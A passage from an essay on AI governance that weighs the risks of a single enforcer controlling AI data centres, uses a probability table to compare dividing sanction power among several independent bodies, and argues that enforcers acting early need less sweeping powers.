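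Powers and Lehmann's model makes a worldwide enforcer look especially dangerous. Some people and companies can leave a country whose government abuses its control of AI, but they would have nowhere to go if a single authority controlled every large data centre. If AI systems carried out its orders, that authority might also need fewer officials, so their refusal to cooperate would be a weaker check. As in the corruption game, it could break the rule itself while enforcing it against everyone else.

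One reply is to divide the power to punish. Suppose five bodies each have an 80% chance of supporting a sanction that is justified and a 10% chance of supporting one that is abusive. If they decide independently, the chances of each kind of failure are:

| Who must agree | Justified sanction fails | Abusive sanction succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One body acting as sole enforcer | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 0.03% | 41% |
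| Three of five | 6% | 0.9% |
| All five | 67% | 0.001% |

Compared with a sole enforcer, requiring three of five bodies to approve a sanction reduces both the risk of abuse and the risk that a defector escapes by winning over enforcers. Requiring all five prevents almost all abuse, but a defector can then escape by winning over only one body. Dividing power loses most of its benefit if the bodies are not independent, for instance because one president appoints them all or the same company funds their political allies.

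Courts can also limit an enforcer's powers, and a law can set a date when those powers expire. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and say that states could still adopt stronger protections. State enforcers would be useful if a federal agency refused to act, but they could do little to stop it from abusing its emergency powers.

Leaving developers unrestrained could also concentrate power, because a company that outgrew every government would answer to no voters or courts. Some risk of an oppressive enforcer may be worth accepting to avoid that. How much risk is acceptable depends on whether the government would be easier to remove than the company, which differs greatly between a democracy with independent courts and a dictatorship.

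Enforcers that act early also need less power. In the growth model's main example, an enforcer could stop the defector's relative growth at the start by removing strength equal to about 7% of its own each year. If it waited three years, it would need to remove 55% a year, and after five years, 222%. A government that waited until an emergency would need much more sweeping powers, and would probably ask for them when people were too frightened to insist on limits. Early powers can expand too, but courts and legislatures have a better chance of controlling an agency while it is small.
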